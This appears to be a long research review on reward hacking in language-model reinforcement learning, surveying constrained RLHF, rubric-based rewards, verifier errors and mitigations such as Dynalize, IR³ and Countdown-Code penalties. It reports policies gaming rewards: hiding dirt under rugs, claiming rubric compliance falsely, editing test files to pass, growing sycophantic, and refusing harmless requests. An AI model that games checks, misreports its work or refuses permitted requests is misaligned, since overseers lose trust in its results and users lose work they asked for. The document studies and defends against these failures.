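A policy's average cost on a sample of prompts may differ from its true average. To account for this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, reserve some prompts for testing. They train the policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. Then they run the policy on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

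The procedure guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the designer chooses. This guarantee covers the average learned cost, not individual replies or actual harm. It assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test and that the sample average is normally distributed. The second assumption is reasonable for a large sample.

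Suppose half of a policy's replies have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of +5. On 4,000 test prompts with δ = 0.1, the upper bound on its average cost is about −2.35. The policy would pass a test that limits average cost to zero, even though half its replies are unsafe.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so their limit of zero need not separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

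In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, every policy passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one run for each. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12, while this method met them. GPT-4 rated this method's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

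### A robot that hides the dirt

With language models, it is hard to tell whether a constraint has closed the gap between proxy and true reward, because nobody can measure the true reward exactly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation where the true reward can be measured exactly. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells. It can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that look clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

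A robot trained on the sensor alone learned to cover dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering and another if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. Training subtracted twice the cost from the reward, and this multiplier was fixed, so the method was a penalty rather than an adaptive constraint.

Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's hands. The rise in the proxy reward over an episode therefore equals the true reward plus the cost:

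| Training | Rise in proxy reward | True reward (out of 4) | Cost | Coverings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensor minus twice the cost | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A hard limit on the cost would put a lower bound on the true reward for any given proxy reward. This works because the designer could list every way to fool the sensor, which nobody can do for a reward model that scores open-ended text.

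The penalty stopped the coverings, but one unit of cost remained. Osei writes that the final policy abandoned no dirt, but the remaining cost means that the robot ended the episode with undelivered dirt. The weight of 2 was also weaker than it looks because the robot discounted later rewards by 5% per step, so a penalty 14 or more steps away counted for less than the one point it earned immediately by picking up dirt.

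Besides having the penalty, the constrained robot trained for 800 episodes instead of the other robot's 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the robot trained on the sensor alone. The penalty discouraged hiding dirt, but the robot apparently needed the demonstrations to learn to deliver it.

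## What happens when the constraints are written rules scored by a program or a judge?

Osei could list every way for the cleaning robot to fool its sensor. Designers of language models attempt something similar when they write rules for what a good response must and must not contain, then reward the policy for following them. These explicit rules replace the reward model's learned preferences. However, a policy can follow rules without serving their purpose. Many rules also need a language model to check them, and a policy can exploit that model's mistakes.

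### Rules a program can check

A program can reliably check rules that concern only form, such as a limit on how often a word may appear. IFTrain, a public training set, attaches rules of this kind to ordinary user requests. A response earns a reward of 1 if it follows all its rules and 1/256 if it breaks any, whether or not it does what the user asked.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on this reward with GRPO. The median answer to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, by which point the reward had levelled off at its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The policy's whole answer was "China", which received the maximum score. More words would have earned nothing and could have broken the rule.

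The answers became shorter than the reward alone would explain. At step 390, 38% of them had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. But half of all answers had 18 words or fewer, so at least 12% had fewer than 30 words and scored below 0.8, which means they still broke a rule.

Goldstein and colleagues propose an alternative, LIFT-Train, which differs in two ways. First, each task has a topic and an outline, and each rule applies to one section, so a rule can require German only in the section on history. Second, some rules concern content, such as requiring a section to explain how a championship began, and a language model judges whether the answer follows them. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and all other rules for 90%. With this reward, the same model's median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

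The content rules seem to have prevented the collapse, since a version without outlines, which applied its rules to the whole answer, didn't collapse either. That version resembled IFTrain in format but not in topics, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

Goldstein and colleagues write that a well-formatted answer without meaningful content scores close to zero, but their formula can give such an answer a much higher score. The 90% share includes formal rules such as word counts. If a task has equal numbers of formal and content rules, an answer that follows the outline and every formal rule but no content rule scores 55%. An answer that also has the content still scores higher, and that difference is enough for GRPO, whereas the two answers would tie under IFTrain's reward.

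Limiting a rule to one section made the judge more accurate. Human annotators labelled 305 rule-response pairs, all with content or layout rules, and found 78 violations. The judge caught 10 of them when given the whole document and 33, still fewer than half, when given only the relevant passage.

### Rules that need a judge

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) are an early example of using written rules in a reward. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) credit them with showing that natural-language rules can serve directly as rewards for safety. The designers declared which kinds of response should rank above others, and these rankings determined the rules' weights.

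For example, suppose one rule detects refusals and another detects lecturing. For a dangerous request, the designer ranks a polite refusal first, a lecturing refusal second and compliance last, with each scoring at least one point more than the next. If the weights are w₁ for refusing and w₂ for lecturing, the three responses score w₁, w₁ + w₂ and 0. So w₂ can be at most −1, and w₁ + w₂ must be at least 1. The smallest weights that work are 2 for refusing and −1 for lecturing. These ordering constraints apply to two weights, not to a whole network. The same weights also give two points for refusing a harmless request, unless the designer ranks responses to harmless requests too.

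More recent systems write a separate rubric for each prompt, meaning a weighted list of criteria. A verifier, usually a language model, decides whether the response meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

R = (Σ over positive weights of wₖ gₖ + Σ over negative weights of |wₖ| (1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, negative if the criterion describes something undesirable, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for advising when to see a doctor and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that contains only the advice scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

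Each criterion is therefore a soft constraint, and violating it lowers the reward by at most its weight. Even a small weight matters under strong optimization. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had 26 criteria on average, and they trained with a KL weight of 0.01. If the criteria have equal weights, meeting one more of them multiplies a response's odds at the exact optimum by exp((1/26)/0.01), or about 47. A verifier that wrongly credits one criterion can raise the odds by the same factor.

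### Credit for criteria that responses don't meet

To measure such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

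Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
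| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

The weak verifier's errors before training gave little indication of its errors later. On the untrained model's medical responses, it wrongly gave credit in 10% of its verdicts. By the end of training, most of the new credits it gave were wrong. This is the usual gap between the responses used in an audit and those the trained policy produces, but here the errors came from a verifier misapplying constraints that the designer had written.

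Some of the rise in exploitation may reflect slower learning. Once a policy has learned the criteria it can actually meet, it receives fewer correct new credits, so wrong ones make up a larger share even if their number stays constant. But the responses also eventually got worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation with the weak verifier.

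Some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes, since the strong verifier agreed with human experts about as often as the panel members did. But requiring all three members to reject a credit makes the measure conservative.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds, with language models doing the classification:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
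- In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the response had stated it.
- In 29%, the response touched on the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Training increased the number of errors without changing those proportions much. A better verifier therefore seems to reduce these errors without eliminating any one kind.

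Policies can also learn to influence the verifier directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they omitted the derivation the user had asked for. By step 600, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41% of prompt groups. The rubric gives GRPO no training signal in these groups because every response gets the same score.

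Since panels are expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no verifier. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy sees only the question. Their measure rises as this difference shrinks, which happens as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The verifier's score kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. In the medical run with the weak verifier, however, stopping at the measure's peak would have saved only about 2 points out of 100 on the panel's score.

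### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect verifier would still enforce only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

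| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The prompt for the judges without a rubric still instructed them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects the experimenters' own declared preference, though that preference is reasonable for medical advice.

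The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. By weight, 90.2% of the criteria check that something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% check that something bad is absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rewarding inclusion also lengthened the average response from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, whereas a length penalty in an earlier experiment made policies terser and more confident.

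*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that because the expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each criterion, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, and is much easier to learn. In tests on 300 clinical cases, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward substantially. The figures from Mahmoud and colleagues fit this account. After training, responses met 35 percentage points more of the criteria for safety disclaimers, but only 13 points more of those for specific factual assertions.

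This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. For a given prompt, versions of the response that met more presence criteria were longer and contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not rise, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims. On HealthBench prompts, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller drop also fits the explanation, but the prompts and rubrics differ in other ways. A direct test would train policies on the same rubrics with different weights for absence criteria.

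Rubrics written by language models can reward dishonesty. In one case from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not support a definite answer, but a response that stated a preventive probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes adding an objective for precision. Its judging scale rates both how much of the rubric a response covers and whether every part of the response is necessary.

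### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding gaps in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. One language model writes a response that passes every criterion but has a serious defect. In the paper's example, the rubric checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response can add that Paris is in Asia and keep full marks. A separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the method accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses credit and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

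On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 73.97% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad response, and to 72.80% when it wrote a response without deliberate defects. The repairs didn't make the rubrics much longer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

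These pairs are fixed, so they provide little evidence about optimization. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. It also led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests that its advantage did not come only from longer responses. These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track a proxy score and a better judge's score during training.

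RubricArmor repairs omissions and vague wording but does not correct the verifier's errors. It also covers only defects that a language model proposes, and a policy may find others over thousands of training steps.

### Changing which criteria count

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drop a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three and leaving their wording unchanged. They score all 16 responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable. The method is meant to prevent a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from earning credit at every step.

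Dropout does not make the shortcut less profitable on average, however. Let δₖ be the amount by which a response's verdict on criterion k exceeds the group average. Its lead under the full rubric, before GRPO rescales it, is the sum of wₖδₖ. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, independently of the others, then

average lead = (1 − f) · Σ wₖδₖ

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ²

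GRPO's rescaling removes the factor 1 − f but not the added variance. Suppose one response leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of ten. With f = 0.5, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Policies learn more slowly from noisier rewards, so the policy should pick up narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

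They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge, on benchmarks whose rubrics did not appear in training. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge gave these scores:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
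| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, and it reduced the later decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

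The gain in medicine may be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. In the one setting with repeated runs, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, two runs with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2 and 23.1 over the late steps. The run without dropout averaged 23.2, so dropout gained either 3 points or nothing. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

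A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, dropping them independently removes the requirement 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a group removes it 50% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs there, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

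Neither version fixes gaps in the rubric, because a random selection of criteria cannot penalize an error that the full list omits. The stronger judge also scored responses against rubrics, so the experiment does not show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the results.

### Requiring evidence for credit

The third reply concerns the verifier. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gives it credit, which Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit.

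To measure how often judges credit responses that lack the required content, the researchers took 1,000 responses that judges had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a chosen criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. So for GPT-4o-mini, the presence of the required content changed the verdict only about one time in nine.

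One such error can reverse the direction of GRPO's update on a response. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.2 of the first score is vacuous credit. The first response is above the average of 0.5, so training makes it more probable. With the correct score of 0.4, it would be below the new average of 0.45, and training would make it less probable.

In MetaRubric, the judge separately scores whether the response satisfies each criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit for each criterion is the lowest of its three scores. MetaRubric also caps the total reward if the response makes unsupported claims anywhere, and reduces it for irrelevant or padded text. These two adjustments address some of what individual rubrics omit. For most tasks, a small model must also answer factual questions using only the response. Between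 training stages, the method raises the weights of criteria that the policy often fails and clarifies ambiguous wording.

On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, accuracy was much higher than with ordinary GRPO and an unchanging judge. Other versions of the training algorithm, with no change to how the judge awards credit, achieved most of the same gain:

| Policy | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
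|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Each figure comes from one run, so the differences of 0.2 to 1.8 points between the last two columns could be chance.

The evidence checks also contributed less than the changes to the rubric. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 13.0. Removing the checks lowered that score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. All the checks except the factual questions depend on a language model's judgment, and the factual questions can test only facts that the designers thought to ask about.

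Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 10.6 that ordinary GRPO reached with the original rubric. The revisions apparently helped because they responded to errors the policy was making at the time.

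## Can new constraints keep up with a policy that is still learning?

A designer who states every constraint before training has to guess what the policy will exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of that guesswork with Dynalize, a method that adds constraints during training. MetaRubric does this too, but Dynalize works with a learned reward model. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score, and the list of penalties changes during training.

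### Writing penalties during training

Every five training steps, a large language model, the proposer, reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the current penalties. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, since training already discourages the rest. It must describe each flaw precisely enough for a judge to check it on a single response, and it needs examples from at least two prompts. A second check rejects flaws that the current penalties already cover. Each round adds at most one penalty.

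A smaller language model, the judge, checks every new response against the whole list. The reward at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and the sum runs over the penalties active at that step. The verdict h_j is 1 if the judge finds flaw j in the response and 0 if not. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 points means that annotators prefer a reply 62% of the time, so one penalty is mild, but a reply with four flaws loses 2 points. If no response in a step triggers a penalty, Dynalize retires it.

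As in GRPO, a penalty affects the update only when some responses to a prompt incur it and others don't. If all 16 responses start with "Okay", penalizing that opening doesn't change the update. In general, if a share q of the responses has a flaw, the pressure against it is proportional to q(1 − q), which is greatest when half the responses have the flaw and shrinks as the share approaches 0% or 100%.

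Flaws are therefore best caught before they become universal, but the proposer's small sample makes very early detection unlikely. A sample of 32 responses contains examples from at least two prompts 84% of the time if 10% of responses have the flaw, but only 4% of the time if 1% do. These figures assume that responses are independent and that the proposer notices every example.

### Results on counselling and stories

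Baldo and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps of 512 responses each. In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the writing task, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences.

External benchmarks served as the measure of true quality. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients and rates them from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

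| Measure | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher scores but worse responses, which is reward hacking. With Dynalize, quality also fell after the best checkpoint, but by much less. Stopping the ordinary counselling run at its best checkpoint would have recovered two-thirds of the 0.45-point gap late in training, though finding that checkpoint requires the benchmark.

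The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and rated the benchmarks, so its ratings might favour policies that avoid the flaws it proposed penalising. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the advantage doesn't depend on one judge. However, about half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, much the same flaws that the penalties target. Scores on the other four criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

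The experiment compared Dynalize only with training on the reward model alone, so it doesn't show whether updating the list produced the gain or whether a good fixed list would have done as well.

### What the counselling penalties caught

The proposer wrote 20 counselling penalties in 40 rounds. Five penalize explanations the patient did not ask for, such as how a technique affects the nervous system. Others penalize asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, hedging, offering menus of options, and putting dashes between nearly every clause. One penalizes telling patients what they have realized before they have said so.

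Many of these habits do little harm in a single reply but become a problem when they appear everywhere. Under the reward model alone, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew the same way under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. In the writing task, almost every story from the ordinary run eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

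At the end of the ordinary counselling run, replies averaged more than four of the listed flaws, almost three times as many as at the start. Replies from the Dynalize policy averaged fewer than two, so the penalties seem to have kept flaws near their starting level. The same judge applied the penalties and counted the flaws, so a policy that had learned to produce flaws the judge misses would look better than it was.

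Premature insights, stacked questions and conversational filler, three of the most common habits, persisted at low rates until the end, so their penalties stayed on the list. Such persistence would be expected if the pressure from a penalty fades as the flaw becomes rare. Rarer habits, including five that the proposer caught between steps 152 and 182, disappeared within a few steps. However, a penalty can be retired too early. In the writing task, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, then retired, and had to be restored at step 45.

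### Correcting the reward model instead

The penalties also provide training data for repairing the reward model. Baldo and colleagues took counselling replies that triggered no penalty and scored highly under the original reward model, and paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model.

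A policy trained on the new reward model still exploited it. The reward model's score rose throughout training, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. There was no sign of this in the reward model's accuracy on its test comparisons, which was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before.

When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model, the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the original ones. The new flaws included one-word sign-offs such as "Night." and asking how an exercise felt when the patient hadn't tried it yet. The sign-offs may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties concern padding and a one-word reply avoids all of those. But at least six of the 15 closely resemble earlier penalties, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists. The retraining left some old exploits in place and allowed new ones.

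Repeated retraining has worked better. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, labeled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and retrained the reward model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed most when they kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from its original state. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. When they continued training the previous round's policy, it did not recover from early over-optimization.

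The labels may explain much of the difference from Baldo and colleagues' result. Wolf and colleagues labeled every new comparison with their measure of true quality. Baldo and colleagues relied on the judge's verdicts and the original reward model's scores, so any flaw that neither the judge nor the reward model detected could end up in the preferred replies.

Lowering suspect rewards during training may also work better than retraining the reward model on known exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to find exploits and a classifier to recognize them from the reward model's internal state. The sycophancy rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 34.1% before reinforcement learning to 67.6% after ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits reduced the rate to 43.1%.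 Keeping the reward model and scaling down the rewards of responses the classifier suspected reduced it to 36.4%.

### Inferring what a policy was rewarded for

The same group's other method starts after training has finished. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use only responses from the policy before and after training, without access to the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

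R(x, y) / β = log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + log Z(x)

so, for a given prompt, the responses that training made relatively more probable must be the ones with higher rewards. To estimate the reward, they show a network one response from the trained policy and four from the original policy, and train it to pick out the first. In tests with five known reward models, the estimated scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

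They then break the estimated reward into a sum of contributions from many features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal state with a few active features at a time. Finding the exploited features requires about 100 to 500 examples already identified as reward hacking. A feature counts as exploited if it raises the reward on these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. In a test of length bias, this method picked out 22 features, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats.

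The reward now has a clean part and an exploited part. One version of the method trains the policy further to

maximize E[R_clean], subject to E[R_hack] ≤ ε

with a KL penalty for moving away from the trained policy. The limit ε is typically 10% to 20% of the exploited reward the policy earned before the repair. An adaptive multiplier enforces it, as in Safe RLHF.

In a controlled test with 7-billion-parameter models, the adaptive multiplier raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.35. In a separate test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the exploited part did about as well, with a true reward of 4.38 and 8.2% of harmless requests refused. The adaptive multiplier's main advantage here was that nobody had to choose the weight.

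The limit covers only the features that the labelled examples reveal. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these examples requires some idea of what the exploitation looks like.

### When cheating is easy to check

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task with an exact true reward. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Since it can edit both, it can change the target or the test instead of solving the puzzle. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

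The policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After GRPO training on the proxy reward, in five passes over 4,000 puzzles, it cheated on more than 96% of test puzzles.

To discourage this, they reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The reward for an honest failure was still 0. If the policy can always cheat successfully, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of success exceeds 1 − p. That threshold is 75% at the smallest penalty and 25% at the largest, which may be why larger penalties suppressed cheating better.

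All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and true performance recovered and kept improving. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but true performance fell to zero with the stricter wording and to about 40% with the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result, a true reward of about 0.78. The largest penalty also reduced cheating on a separate programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

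The penalty formula uses the true reward, but cheating in this task always involves changing a file, so a file comparison could replace the true reward. Few tasks offer such a reliable detector. In another coding task, *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small penalty weights left much of the exploitation in place, while large ones cut it to 1–5% of passing solutions. It also found that a weak detector stopped working during training.

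### What the methods can miss

Each method relies on someone or something recognizing the flaw:

| Method | What it needs to know | What happens to a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Dynalize | How to recognize a flaw from sampled responses | It keeps its reward and can spread |
| IR³ | Responses before and after training, plus labelled examples of exploitation | It counts as clean reward, which further training maximizes |
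| Countdown-Code's penalty | Whether each response cheated | It earns as much as a correct answer |
| Repeated retraining | New preference judgments in every round | The next reward model may still favour it |

Dynalize's judge can also fail after the proposer has succeeded. If the policy changes a habit just enough that the judge misses it, the penalty stops triggering and Dynalize retires it, as it would if the habit had disappeared. The proposer may later detect the new form and write another penalty. The opposite error, penalizing good replies, can last longer because the penalty stays active for as long as the policy keeps writing them, and Dynalize has no step for checking whether an active penalty is justified.

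### Convergence or a growing list

If Dynalize were running out of exploits to find, new penalties should become less frequent. The dates at which they joined the list give a mixed answer:

| Training steps | New counselling penalties | New writing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 6 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 2 |

The discovery of new penalties slowed in the writing task but not in counselling, where the list was still growing at step 200. The counselling count overstates the number of separate problems because the list contains near-repeats, including two late penalties for unrequested explanations. Most of the late penalties also concerned rare habits that soon disappeared, so the newest entries mattered less than the early ones.

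The dates also don't show whether earlier penalties caused the later flaws, as bias substitution would predict. The ordinary policy had many of the listed flaws too, so some of them would probably have appeared anyway.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the list of constraints keeps growing. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B to devise strategies under simulated regulations. After each iteration, they wrote a rule against every loophole the model had found, and strategies that broke these rules earned no reward. The new rules pushed the policy towards loopholes that were harder to detect, and the researchers conclude that the process does not converge. However, their reward gave extra credit for beating the previous best score, so the policy had a stronger incentive to search for new loopholes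 than it would under Dynalize.
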